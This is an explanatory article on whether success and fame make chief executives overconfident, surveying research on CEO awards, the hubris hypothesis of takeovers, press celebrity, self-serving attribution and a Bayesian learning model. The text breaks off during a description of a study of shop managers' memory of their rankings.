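# Superstar chief executives and overconfidence built by past success

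## What a superstar chief executive is, and what overconfidence means

A superstar CEO is a chief executive with far higher public standing than their peers. Researchers usually identify one by a national business award, such as a place among *Business Week*'s Best Managers or *Chief Executive* magazine's CEO of the Year. Editors and panels of judges tend to give these awards to people whose companies have been doing very well. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008) found that in the years after the award, winners' companies did worse than before, and worse than the companies of executives who had looked just as likely to win.

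Sports fans speak of a jinx on athletes who appear on the cover of *Sports Illustrated*, and business journalists coined the phrase "CEO disease" for executives who decline once they reach the top. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since an extreme result usually includes luck and a more ordinary one tends to follow. Another explanation is that success and applause make executives overconfident, so that they believe in their own ability, rank or accuracy more than the evidence justifies, and then make bad decisions. Testing that explanation requires separating several ideas that people often treat as one, starting with the different kinds of fame.

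### Reputation, status and celebrity

An executive's reputation is what investors, customers and others expect of them based on their record. Status is their standing relative to others, and onlookers infer much of it from the executive's associations, such as the boards they sit on and the prominent firms that deal with them. Celebrity combines wide public attention with positive feeling, so it excludes executives who are widely known but disliked, as well as those admired by only a few people. Rindova, Pollock and Hayward (2006), in *Celebrity Firms*, drew these distinctions for companies, taking the idea of celebrity from research on individuals, and the distinctions apply fairly easily to chief executives.

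Someone who has profitably run an industrial valve maker for twenty years may have an excellent reputation and no celebrity. The reverse also happens. Rindova and her co-authors open with a 2000 magazine profile that compared the energy company Enron to a young Elvis Presley crashing a country-club dance. Enron went bankrupt the following year. They treat celebrity as a property of the relationship between a person or company and an audience, so it can grow or collapse while the person stays the same.

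Reputation and status rest mainly on people's attempts to judge quality, while celebrity, a mix of attention and warm feeling created largely by the press, has a large emotional part. *Which of these things are not like the others?*, by Pollock, Lashley and colleagues, sorts all three, along with stigma, by their rational, emotional and moral content. They also differ in speed. Reputation builds up over time, as *Reputation Research at a Crossroads* (2023) stresses, whereas a magazine can raise an executive's status in a single issue. Awards therefore appeal to researchers, who can compare the periods before and after a known date. But an award doesn't isolate the effect of any one of the three, because it raises status and celebrity together, and the judges chose the winner partly on the record that had already built the reputation.

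### Why small differences bring very unequal rewards

The word "superstar" entered economics with Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*, which sought to explain why a few performers earn enormous sums while others who are nearly as good earn little. Rosen's explanation requires two conditions. First, buyers must regard a lesser performer as a poor substitute for a better one, so that hearing ten mediocre singers does not add up to hearing one great singer. Second, one seller must be able to serve a very large market at little extra cost, as a singer can through recordings. If two recordings cost the same and most listeners slightly prefer one of them, most of the money goes to the singer they prefer. Earnings then rise much faster than talent, so the gap in pay between first and second place is a poor measure of the gap in ability.

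Chief executives have scale because their decisions affect a whole company, not because they can sell copies of their work. Suppose one candidate would make a company worth 1% more than the next-best candidate would. That difference is $5 million at a company worth $500 million and $500 million at a company worth $50 billion, so the larger company can afford to pay heavily for a slight edge. It cannot get the same result by hiring several weaker candidates. Autor's lecture slides, *Superstars & Mediocrities* (2026), give the chief executive as an example of an indivisible job, which an employer has to assign to one person because it cannot combine many workers into one "super-worker". In such jobs, pay need not be proportional to skill.

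Malmendier and Tate observed in 2008 that the market for top American executives had moved close to Rosen's description over the previous two decades, with income and public attention concentrated on a few. This concentration did not necessarily benefit shareholders. Economists have shown that contests with prizes for rank can give every competitor a good reason to work hard, but the contest for fame is run by journalists rather than shareholders, and nothing in its design controls how the winner behaves afterwards.

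Not everyone accepts that stars are more talented than their rivals, even slightly. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) reports no agreement on how talent and success are related in the arts, and argues that stars can emerge among equally gifted people because audiences enjoy following the same names as everyone else. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) argues that very unequal earnings can also arise in markets without Rosen's special conditions, where they may reflect real differences in quality. Very unequal rewards are therefore poor evidence of either large or small differences in ability, so winners cannot infer their own superiority from the size of the prize.

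### Three kinds of overconfidence

That winner would be making a mistake about rank. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors, including this one.

Overestimation means believing that one's ability, performance or chance of success is better than it is. In one review, about 64% of the empirical studies examined this form of overconfidence. The standard business example is a merger in which a chief executive expects to save $300 million a year by combining two companies when $100 million is realistic. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) bases its account of bad mergers on errors of this sort.

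Overplacement means ranking oneself too high against others. Only about 5% of the studies examined it under that name, though many more studied it as the "better-than-average effect". Entering a new market is a natural example, since success there depends on being better than the other entrants. In *Overconfidence*, Collins describes research in which people overrated their standing in markets that looked easy and underrated it in markets that looked hard, which too few of them entered.

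Overprecision means being too sure that one's estimates are right. A finance chief who forecasts next year's stock-market return within a band of two percentage points, when returns often swing by twenty, is overprecise even if the middle of the band is sensible. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina note in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (2020) that researchers have looked for this error in finance chiefs' forecasts of the S&P 500 and in how narrow companies' ranges are when they forecast their own earnings.

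The three kinds of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 short trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and paid them for accurate guesses of their own scores and those of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores (1.50 out of ten against a true 0.71) but believed they had done worse than others. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their scores (8.64 against a true 8.86) but believed they had beaten the other person by more than they had. Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. The ranges people were about 90% confident in contained the true score 73% of the time.

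Moore and Healy explain the reversal with simple arithmetic. People who know something imperfectly settle on an estimate between what they expected beforehand and what they have since observed:

estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × new evidence

The weight w lies between zero and one and is larger when the evidence is poorer. People have worse evidence about others than about themselves, so their guesses about others stay closer to the old expectation. For example, a chief executive might expect sales to grow by 5% and then see them grow by 9% because the whole industry is booming. Knowing little about competitors, the executive guesses that their sales grew by 7%, halfway between the two figures. Competitors' sales also grew by 9%, so the executive wrongly believes the company outgrew them by two percentage points.

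This suggests that a run of good results in an easy period should inflate an executive's sense of rank more than the estimate of their own performance, and that some overconfidence after success would appear even in people who reason fairly and aren't vain. It is uncertain how well findings from trivia quizzes apply to chief executives. Competitors publish their sales, which should soon correct the error in my example's 2% gap, but an error about the quality of their judgment could last because they publish no measure of it.

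### A mistaken belief or a taste for risk

Overconfidence is an error of belief, unlike a willingness to take known risks. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 30% chance of returning $250 million, so that on average it loses money. One executive knows the odds and goes ahead because the gamble appeals to them, while another goes ahead because they believe the chance is 60%. The two decisions look identical to an outsider until someone produces the true odds. The second executive, if persuaded, then drops the project, while the first still goes ahead.

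Researchers who cannot ask executives what they believe have to infer it, most commonly from when they cash in their stock options. These options give executives the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's job and much of their wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious person would cash in valuable options early and put the money into other investments. In their 2004 paper on mergers, Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they held options into the final year before expiry even though the share price was at least 40% above the fixed price.

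Executives who hold on to their stock options might simply mind risk less. Malmendier and Tate had two replies. First, holding on earned these executives no more, on average, than cashing in earlier and buying the S&P 500 would have, so they do not seem to have had inside knowledge. Second, investors marked down the buyer's shares more sharply when one of these executives announced a takeover bid. If the executives were only less timid than most, shareholders with diversified investments should have welcomed them. The second reply is stronger, but it works best against the idea that the executives were merely indifferent to risk. An executive who enjoys gambling for its own sake could also make bids that shareholders dislike.

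Kaplan and colleagues list other reasons for holding options besides overconfidence, including tax deferral and board rules. They then compared the measure with a consulting firm's long structured interviews with candidates for senior posts. Of the 67 candidates who later ran public companies, nine held their options in the way the measure treats as a sign of overconfidence, and those nine had scored lower on listening and on openness to criticism. That fits overconfidence better than a taste for risk. But nine people is a very small sample, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself.

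### Roll's hypothesis about takeovers

In finance, the idea that executives' misplaced faith in their own judgment costs shareholders money goes back to Richard Roll's 1986 article *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*. Roll was trying to explain why companies pay an acquisition premium, an amount above the target's market price before the bid, when the buyer's shareholders so often gain nothing. Management researchers use "hubris" to mean exaggerated self-confidence in a leader, and *The Origin of Failure* (2017) describes a rapid increase in studies of it.

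*Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A* summarises his explanation as a combination of competition between bidders and errors of valuation. Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, illustrates the underlying problem, the winner's curse, with companies bidding for oil rights. Suppose the rights are worth $100 million to any company, and five companies estimate them at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but if each company bids 10% below its own estimate, the most optimistic one wins and pays $108 million.

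A listed takeover target already has a market price, and a buyer who values the company below that price quietly drops the idea, so the errors that lead to bids are overestimates. A careful buyer would distrust any estimate far above the market price, but Roll thought most managers make too few bids in a career to learn this, and convince themselves that their valuation is right. In Moore and Healy's terms, Roll's buyer suffers mainly from overprecision.

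Early evidence fitted the pattern. *Overpaying in Corporate Takeovers* examined 96 acquisitions completed between 1974 and 1983 and found that the winning premium exceeded, on average, the market's estimate of the takeover's gains. When the premium exceeded that estimate, the buyer's shares returned 14% less than expected around the deal; in the remaining cases, they returned 13.4% more than expected. Direct tests remained rare, according to *The Hubris Hypothesis* (2017), which adds two that provide strong evidence of overbidding.

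Executives may overbid for reasons other than overconfidence. In *What is the Price of Hubris?*, Hietala, Kaplan and Robinson (2003) calculated that Viacom overpaid by more than $2 billion when it won the film company Paramount in 1994. They could explain this by overconfidence or by large private benefits, such as the pleasure of owning a studio. Sumner Redstone, who controlled Viacom, held more than three-quarters of its shares by value, so most of the loss was his own. Carelessness with other people's money is therefore an unlikely explanation, but he may still have overpaid for the pleasure of owning a studio.

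Overconfidence need not lead to a higher bid. An executive who thinks the company is worth $12 billion when the market values it at $10 billion will think that buying a $1 billion target with new shares means giving up $1.2 billion of stock. Unlike Roll, Malmendier and Tate expected such an executive to buy too eagerly when the company has cash and to pass up some good deals when it does not.

### The chain from success to worse decisions

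These ideas form a chain. An executive succeeds, and the press and award judges praise them. The executive then takes the credit through what psychologists call self-serving attribution, the habit of crediting successes to oneself and blaming failures on circumstances. This makes the executive overconfident, and their decisions get worse. Colleagues, directors and investors hesitate to challenge someone so admired, so the errors last longer.

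Each step is plausible, but any one of them could fail. An executive may enjoy the praise without believing it, or may become overconfident but have a board that blocks a bad merger. Most studies cover one or two of the steps, and none has followed the same executives through all of them.

| Study | What the researchers observed | What they did not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Malmendier and Tate, on awards | Awards, then company results and the winner's conduct | The winner's beliefs |
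| Malmendier and Tate, on mergers | Signs of overconfidence, then takeovers | Where the overconfidence came from |
| Moore and Healy | Quiz results, then beliefs about them | Fame, or decisions with large stakes |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Personality ratings, then option holding | Any change after success |

The largest gap in the evidence is on whether success changes a person, as the argument requires. The main option measure treats overconfidence as a fixed trait, and the interviews that Kaplan and colleagues used mostly took place before the candidates became chief executives. Malmendier and Tate allowed for executives who become overconfident in office by separating out the years after someone first held an option to the end of its term. But this shows only when the overconfidence first became visible, and it may have begun much earlier. In most of these data, an executive who was always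 overconfident, gambled heavily and happened to win would look the same as one whom success had changed.

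## How press coverage makes a chief executive a celebrity

Hayward, Rindova and Pollock (2004) argued in *Believing one's own press* that the press gives some chief executives too much credit for their companies' results, and that executives who believe the coverage become overconfident. This is the best-known account of how fame could change executives, rather than just find those who were already overconfident. The article is theoretical and does not test whether this happens to real executives.

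### From a magazine profile to a stubborn strategy

A company's profit depends on prices, competitors, interest rates and the work of thousands of people, but a journalist has a page or two to explain it. Hayward says in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Celebrity CEOs Might Be Hazardous To Firms' Health Says CU-Boulder Professor* that journalists need a short, simple explanation, so they often attribute too much of what a company does to its chief executive. Readers, who like to think that individuals are in control, accept this explanation.

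In the model, journalists celebrate a chief executive when the company's actions are both distinctive and consistent. Distinctive actions are harder to attribute to conditions across the industry. If every airline cuts routes in the same year, a reader thinks of the price of fuel, but if one airline cuts routes while the others expand, the reader looks for a reason inside that airline. Consistency makes accident a less likely explanation, because a series of unusual moves looks like somebody's policy.

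Journalists find it especially easy to credit executives who make the same moves in different industries. Hayward's example is "Chainsaw" Al Dunlap, who cut costs and laid off large numbers of staff at companies in industries from packaging to household appliances. Colourful behaviour also makes it easier for journalists to write about a company's actions as the executive's own. Richard Branson of the Virgin Group, for example, wore a bridal gown to launch Virgin's bridal products.

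A journalist can exaggerate an executive's contribution without printing anything false. Suppose profits rise by $100 million, of which $70 million comes from cheaper raw materials and $30 million from the executive's cost-cutting. If an article reports the rise and describes the cuts but omits the raw materials, its readers will credit the executive with more than three times what the cuts earned. Pollock calls such stories "dramatized realities" (quoted in Butcher, 2025, *Two Factors that Make Some CEOs Celebrities*). In Pollock's view, the press basically tells the truth but shapes it to engage readers, and executives end up with credit for luck or for work that took a whole team.

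Then the executive reads the article and believes it. In the example, the executive thinks the cost-cutting earned $100 million and expects another round to earn about as much. Moore and Healy call this overestimation. Hayward and colleagues expected such an executive to persist too long with the actions that had earned the praise. They used "hubris" only for overconfidence that leads the company into bad decisions. Persistence would also make the company look more consistent, which would give journalists more reason to credit the executive.

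The model makes these predictions:

- Among companies with equally good results, those with unusual and steady strategies should produce more celebrity chief executives.
- Press accounts of those companies should give the chief executive more credit than the facts support.
- Executives who accept these accounts should become more confident about their past actions and future abilities, while executives who shrug them off should not.
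- Executives who accept them should keep to the celebrated strategy for too long, leaving their companies slower to adapt to new competition.

### Why people credit the person in charge

Journalists, like other people, tend to explain what others do by their character and to overlook their circumstances, a bias psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A customer who gets a curt answer from a waiter concludes that the waiter is rude and doesn't consider that the waiter may be covering for two sick colleagues. A company's circumstances are harder to see than a restaurant's, and the chief executive may be the only person at the company outsiders can name.

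In a 1985 article, Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich called the habit of attributing an organisation's results to its leader the "romance of leadership". They wanted to explain why enthusiasm for leadership showed no sign of fading when some research suggested that leaders affect results much less than people assume. They combined archival research on interest in leadership, including the media's, with three experiments in which people judged what had caused an organisation's results. Bligh and Schyns report in *The Romance Lives On* that when results were extremely good or extremely bad, participants attributed them to the leader more than to equally likely causes, such as subordinates or outside conditions.

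Extreme results tend to be followed by more average ones, a pattern called regression to the mean. If observers credit a CEO most when results are extreme, they give superstar CEOs the most praise just when their companies' results are most likely to fall back towards the average.

Meindl and his co-authors thought that people hold on to this belief because it reassures them. Collinson, Jones and Grint (2018), in *‘No More Heroes’*, restate the argument that crediting the leader offers a simple way to understand complicated and unpredictable events, even though outside forces probably limit what any one leader contributes.

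Later evidence is more mixed. According to Bligh and Schyns, a 2003 study by Gibson and Schroeder found that people blamed senior managers more than junior staff for failures but did not give them more credit for successes. This fits the model poorly, because celebrity depends on credit. The study also found that people assigned more credit and more blame to individuals than to groups, which fits the model better.

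In a follow-up experiment from 1987, Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 MBA students a fact sheet about a company that was performing well. The sheets differed only in whether they credited the performance to the company's leadership, its employees, the market or changes in regulation. Students who read the leadership explanation rated the company as more profitable and less risky than the others did. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues tried to replicate the effect in four studies, reported in *The Romance of Leadership* (2023), but their results did not support it.

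Hammond and colleagues first copied the original design closely, with 292 MBA students and then 448 working adults. Two larger studies, of 589 and 594 people, added failing companies and female leaders. They calculated that the explanation students read in 1987 accounted for about 6% to 12% of the variation in ratings. In the two larger studies, the effects they were looking for accounted for 1% at most. They did find a trace of the old result when they pooled the two close copies. People rated the company 7.38 on a scale of favourable impressions when its success was credited to leadership, and 6.88 when it was credited to regulation. But they rated it 7.31 when its success was credited to employees, so there was little sign that leadership had a special effect.

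These studies tested whether crediting a leader makes a company look better. The celebrity model depends on a different claim, that people give leaders too much credit, which the 1985 experiments still support. So does a 2009 study by Herrmann and Felfe, which Hammond and colleagues describe. In that study, people prone to romanticise leaders favoured projects whose leader seemed likely to succeed, even when the researchers had told them that the project's success did not depend on the leader.

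Quigley and Hambrick (2015) describe how, between the 1950s and the 2000s, Americans came to see corporate chiefs less as figureheads and more as the people who drive good and bad performance. In Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO*, the Harvard scholar Rakesh Khurana suggests that the change may have started when Lee Iacocca got the credit for the carmaker Chrysler's recovery. Before that, Khurana says, chief executives were about as well known as their chauffeurs. Quigley and Hambrick mention the romance of leadership, the tendency to attribute too much of a company's performance to its leader, as a common explanation for the shift. But this lasting habit cannot by itself explain why celebrity executives became common when they did. Another possible explanation is that chief executives came to matter more, in which case they deserved some of the extra credit.

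### Which executives the press picks out

Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues (2022) tested the model's claims about journalists with real data in *The Push and Pull of Attaining CEO Celebrity*. They followed a sample of chief executives over time to find out why some become celebrities while others with seemingly equal accomplishments do not. Pollock worked on both this study and the 2004 theory, so the test isn't fully independent.

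The researchers drew on studies of media routines, the working habits that determine what becomes news. The University of Virginia's *Professor Jeff Lovelace Examines Celebrity CEOs in the Academy of Management Journal* gives human interest, gatekeeping and proximity as examples. Journalists must hold readers' attention, so they look for someone out of the ordinary, whether or not that person's results are the best in the industry.

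Lovelace and colleagues used coverage in newspapers, magazines, broadcasting and online media to sort executives into non-celebrities, a B-list and an A-list. Journalists were more likely to make celebrities of executives whose companies departed from the industry's usual strategy, which is close to what the 2004 model means by distinctive action. They also favoured women and people who were not white, who were demographically unusual in the job. Self-promotion, for example in press releases, helped too, particularly for these executives, but it did not get anyone without unusual personal attributes onto the A-list. The press also casts celebrities in different roles, such as creator or rebel. Some of the same researchers developed this idea in a theoretical paper, which Arizona State University's *CEO fame is not always good news, ASU research finds* (2018) covers.

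In an article for LSE Business Review, Lovelace and colleagues write that a chief executive's celebrity often has little or only a modest association with performance. They give the example of Marissa Mayer, a rising star at Google whom the press hailed as Yahoo's saviour when she moved there as chief executive. She had no results at Yahoo yet, and the company continued to founder. Success and fame are therefore less closely linked than they appear in studies of award winners, whom judges choose largely for past results.

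Other chief executives can influence how journalists explain a company's results. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Park and Westphal combined archives, interviews and surveys of chief executives and journalists. When white male chief executives discussed another company's poor results with journalists, they were more likely to blame its chief executive if that person was a woman or from a racial minority. White male journalists then became more likely to report that blame. An unusual background can apparently attract personal blame as well as celebrity.

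### Building a following on X

Social media lets executives reach the public without a journalist. Murphy, Song and Zhang (2025), in *The Power of Posting*, studied 320 chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, who used Twitter (now X) between 2009 and 2021. These executives posted more than 250,000 times, an average of about 780 times each, and other users mentioned them 1.6 million times.

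Murphy and colleagues defined social media celebrity as attention multiplied by positive emotional response. Posting more often, using a more positive tone and covering a wider variety of subjects all made celebrity more likely. Frequent posting mainly increased attention, while tone and variety mainly increased positive emotional response.

Being unlike other chief executives online did not help and sometimes backfired, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Study Reveals How CEOs Become Social Media Celebrities* (2025). This surprised Murphy, who had expected originality to help. In an interview for Stevens Institute of Technology's *How Social Media Drives Celebrity CEO Culture*, she said she suspects that executives seem more legitimate when they communicate like their peers.

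That need not contradict the finding that journalists favour nonconformists, because the two studies measured different things. An executive can run a very unorthodox company and still post the usual congratulations to staff. The audiences also differ, since journalists need something new to write about, while followers may be content with cheerful, familiar posts.

The study also found that celebrity on X made later celebrity in the mainstream media more likely, though Murphy says researchers don't yet know how one leads to the other. The findings may not apply to executives who never opened a personal account. It is also hard to tell whether posting makes executives popular or popularity encourages them to post, since most people write more when others respond warmly.

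### Do executives believe their coverage?

The rest of the model depends on executives believing what journalists write about them, and there is little evidence that they do. None of these studies measured an executive's beliefs before and after press praise. In their LSE article, Lovelace and colleagues say that celebrity chief executives often show more complacency, risk-taking and hubris, and other research links recent media praise to higher acquisition premiums. Both findings fit the model, but they would also appear if journalists had simply picked executives who were already overconfident.

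There is some reason to doubt that a magazine could change an executive's mind. Bligh and Schyns suggest that people who work closely with a leader judge the leader more realistically because they see the constraints, although this was untested when they wrote. Nobody is closer to the facts than the chief executive, who in the cost-cutting example has the company's accounts and can see what the raw materials cost. The article would have to outweigh those figures. Vanity might be enough to make the executive believe the article, and colleagues' flattery could have the same effect without any press coverage, but this change of mind is an assumption in the model, with no evidence given for it.

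Confident people could also attract more coverage. An overconfident executive is more likely to bet on a strategy that competitors have rejected, and to stick with it when others would give up. The company's actions then look distinctive and consistent, as they must in the model, and the executive probably also gives more interviews and posts more often. When the executive sticks with the same strategy after becoming famous, outsiders may blame fame for overconfidence that was already there.

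Research on who romanticises leaders makes this more plausible. A 2005 study by Felfe, which Bligh and Schyns review, found that dominant people and people with high self-esteem are more inclined to do so. Felfe and Schyns later found the same of people who want to lead, as Hammond and colleagues note. These findings suggest that many executives believed in the power of leaders long before any journalist praised them, although the studies were not of famous chief executives.

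Coverage may add to the confidence that helped attract it. To separate the two effects, researchers need coverage that varies for reasons unrelated to the executive. Suppose a magazine plans profiles of two equally confident executives with equal results, but drops one because a war breaks out that week. The executive whose profile ran should become more confident than the other if praise builds overconfidence, but not if confidence merely attracts coverage. The press's interest in demographically unusual executives offers a rougher comparison, since confidence doesn't change a person's background. However, women and minorities are more likely to be appointed chief executive when the company is performing poorly, so later differences in their decisions might come from the state of the company they inherited.

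## How crediting success to oneself builds overconfidence

Executives can take too much credit for a success even without praise from the press. Psychologists have documented self-serving attribution for decades, mostly in people who were not famous. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the examples of workers who credit a promotion to their own skill but blame a refusal on an unfair boss, and of drivers who blame accidents on the weather but credit narrow escapes to their own alertness. If executives treat their companies' results the same way, a run of success could make them overconfident before the press praises them.

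### Self-esteem or ordinary inference

One explanation is that people take credit for success because it makes them feel better about themselves. If so, the bias should be stronger when more is at stake, and a 1976 experiment found that it was. People explained their test results in a more self-serving way when researchers presented the test as well established than when they presented it as new and unproven. The explanation also fits a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies and found a weaker bias in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, where self-worth depends more on personal achievement. If this explanation is right, chief executives should be especially prone to the bias, because their results affect their pay, their jobs and what colleagues think of them.

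In 1975, Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued that the same pattern could come from ordinary inference by someone who expected to succeed. Suppose an executive plans a product launch carefully and expects it to go well. If the product sells, the executive sees nothing to explain, because events went as planned. If it flops, the executive asks what went wrong but is unlikely to suspect the plan, because faith in the plan was the reason for expecting success. The executive instead finds another cause, such as a late shipment or a rival's price cut. Each step seems fair, but after ten launches the executive has credited every success to good planning and blamed every failure on something else. The mistake is to look for outside causes only after failures, even though luck may have helped the successes just as much.

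Experiments support this account too. According to Shepperd and colleagues, people who expect to do badly show less of the bias and sometimes reverse it. Several early studies found the bias more often in men than in women, perhaps because they used tasks, such as darts, at which men expected to do well. In studies that used tasks at which women expected to excel, women showed more of the bias than men.

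Most researchers no longer treat the two explanations as rivals, because what people want to believe affects which evidence they look for and how hard they examine it. A student who fails an exam and wonders whether she is clever tends to search her memory for exams she passed. How much each explanation contributes still matters in an executive's case, because clear figures on what caused a success should correct an honest mistake of inference, but someone protecting their self-esteem may find a reason to dismiss the figures.

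The wish to impress others can also lead people to claim more credit than they believe they deserve, or less, because people dislike boasting. In one experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, people claimed more credit for their group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when they expected the whole group to see them. Much of the evidence on executives comes from public statements, which may therefore overstate or understate how much credit the executives privately give themselves.

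### What executives tell their shareholders

Management usually explains the year's results in a letter to shareholders in the company's annual report. Bettman and Weitz (1983) used these letters to study how executives reason about causes. *The justification of organizational performance* (Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer, 1983) examined how companies account for their results. Gong et al. (2024) cite both papers as early demonstrations that managers explain performance to shareholders in a self-serving way.

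Tsang (2002), in *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated Bettman and Weitz's U.S. study with letters from 208 annual reports that companies in Singapore published in 1985 and 1994, and found the same general tendency. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, wrote that researchers had already shown repeatedly that managers take credit for good outcomes.

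But a letter to shareholders is meant to persuade people who can sell their shares. An executive who thinks a boom in demand produced the year's profit may still credit a bold strategy, and advisers may have drafted the letter. Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern reflects what executives believe. Tsang concluded that Bettman and Weitz's data did not clearly favour either self-interest or ordinary inference as the explanation, while the Singapore letters fitted inference better. Gong et al. take the early studies to imply that managers choose their explanations strategically.

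The best evidence that executives assign credit and blame strategically comes from letters in which they accepted blame. In 1984, Salancik and Meindl compared the reasons chief executives gave for results over 18 years at companies with stable and unstable performance. Executives at unstable companies claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more than executives at stable companies did. A habit of protecting self-esteem should have led them to blame outside events more often, because they had more bad results to explain. When they did mention outside events, they also tended to announce changes of executives, which implied that management was dealing with the problem.

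Salancik and Meindl argued that these managers had little real control over results and wanted to look as if they had more. Admitting a mistake suggests that the manager can correct it. Companies whose managers wrote this way went on to perform better, although managers who admit a problem may just be more likely to fix it. Either way, the letters are weak evidence of what the managers believed, since executives may accept blame in print while privately blaming the economy, or claim credit they know they don't deserve.

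Writing to persuade could still change what the writer believes. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) cites a 2019 laboratory experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele in which people became more overconfident when they had a strategic need to impress others. An executive who spends weeks each year explaining to investors why the company's success was no accident has such a need, but we can't tell from the letters alone whether it makes the executive more overconfident.

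### A model of learning about one's own ability

*Learning to be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) models financial market traders who take too much credit for their successes but otherwise reason correctly. The learning part of the model applies to anyone who has to judge their own ability from their results.

In the model, a trader has either high or low ability and does not know which. A high-ability trader succeeds with probability H and a low-ability trader with the smaller probability L. Every result is therefore evidence about the trader's ability, but the trader treats each success as stronger evidence than it is, by a factor g of at least one. After s successes in t attempts, the trader believes that:

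odds of high ability = prior odds × (gH/L)^s × ((1 − H)/(1 − L))^(t − s)

The odds are the probability of having high ability divided by the probability of having low ability, and the prior odds are those the trader started with. Each success multiplies the odds by gH/L, which is more than one, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − L), which is less than one. When g equals one, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence. The trader counts failures correctly, so the formula includes only the credit-taking half of self-serving attribution. A trader who also explained away failures would become even more overconfident.

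Suppose that 30% of executives have high ability and succeed in 70% of their big decisions, while the rest succeed in 50%. A new executive who knows this starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, of having high ability. Each success should multiply those odds by 1.4, and each failure should multiply them by 0.6. After five straight successes, the odds are 0.43 × 1.4^5, or about 2.3, a probability of 70%. If the executive overweights successes with g = 1.5, each success multiplies the odds by 1.4 × 1.5, or 2.1. The same five successes then raise the odds to 17.5, a probability of 95%.

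Most of that rise in confidence is justified, because success is evidence of ability. Only the difference between 70% and 95% is overconfidence. Counting executives also gives the 70% figure. Of 1,000 such executives, 300 have high ability, and about 50 of those will succeed five times in a row. About 22 of the other 700 will do so by luck. An unbiased executive among these 72 would put the chance of having high ability at 70%, but the biased ones are all 95% sure they have it, including the 22 who were only lucky. A board or an award judge who picks people for their unbroken records will pick from these 72.

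Now suppose that five failures follow the five successes. Five successes in ten is the record a low-ability executive should expect, and an unbiased executive would now put the chance of having high ability at 15%. The biased executive puts it at 58%, which is higher than the 30% they started with.

The size of the bias determines whether experience eventually corrects the mistake. The table shows a low-ability executive's estimate of the probability that they have high ability, if they succeed exactly half the time.

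| Decisions so far | No bias (g = 1) | Slight bias (g = 1.1) | Strong bias (g = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 15% | 22% | 58% |
| 20 | 7% | 16% | 81% |
| 40 | 1% | 8% | 98% |
| 100 | Below 0.1% | 1% | Above 99.9% |

With a slight bias, overconfidence peaks early. It starts at zero because the executive has no successes to misread yet. It then grows while the executive is still unsure and each misread success can move the estimate a long way, reaching about nine percentage points after 20 decisions. After that, failures accumulate faster than the bias can offset them, and by the hundredth decision the executive's estimate is almost right. Gervais and Odean found the same pattern in their market, where a trader's expected overconfidence rises early in a career and falls as the trader learns more about their ability from experience.

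Overconfidence also fades in people with high ability, for the simpler reason that they were right about themselves. After seven successes in ten decisions, a person should be 49% sure of having high ability, but someone with the strong bias is 94% sure. After 35 successes in 50 decisions, a person should be 96% sure, so the bias can add at most four percentage points.

With the strong bias, the low-ability executive never learns. One success and one failure together multiply the odds by 2.1 × 0.6, or 1.26, so an even record makes the executive more confident, and more experience only makes matters worse. The tipping point in this example is the value at which a success and a failure cancel out, where g × 1.4 × 0.6 = 1, or g of about 1.19. For other success rates the general formula is:

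g = (L/H) × ((1 − L)/(1 − H))^((1 − L)/L)

The tipping point is lower when the two kinds of executive have similar success rates. If high-ability executives succeeded 60% of the time instead of 70%, the tipping point would be about 1.04, and even a tiny bias would stop a low-ability executive from ever learning. This case may be more realistic for chief executives, because their results depend so heavily on other people and the economy.

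Executives also get few chances to learn, as Roll argued about takeover bids, and could easily retire before their overconfidence starts to fall. Serial acquirers and professional forecasters get more practice. The model also applies only where failures happen often enough for people to count them, so it does not cover rare disasters.

The evidence is mixed for the model's central assumption that people overweight their successes. Huffman and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Eil and Rao found that people changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, but they note that other experiments on the same question had different results. Nobody has measured g for chief executives. Another assumption of the model is that people know what their results were and go wrong only in interpreting them.

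### Managers who remember better results than they had

If people have at most a slight bias, those with years of clear feedback should have lost most of their overconfidence. Huffman and colleagues tested this at a chain of food and beverage shops whose managers competed every quarter for bonuses. The company ranked them all on profit, sales growth, a secret shopper's rating and a regional manager's review. It set the profit targets to allow for each shop's location and other features, so managers could learn from the ranking about themselves as well as their shops. The median bonus was about 36% of basic quarterly salary for managers in the top fifth of the ranking and about 13% for those in the bottom fifth.

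These managers got far better feedback than most chief executives do. Each quarter they received the complete ranking and discussed their results with a senior manager. They also had a small degree of fame, because the company treated rank as the main sign of a good manager and held parties for those near the top.

In late 2015, the researchers asked 239 managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and offered about $22 for a correct prediction. They also asked the managers to recall their exact rank in the second quarter, which the managers had learned roughly two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places. The managers could not check their phones or ask each other, and the researchers promised not to show the answers to the company.

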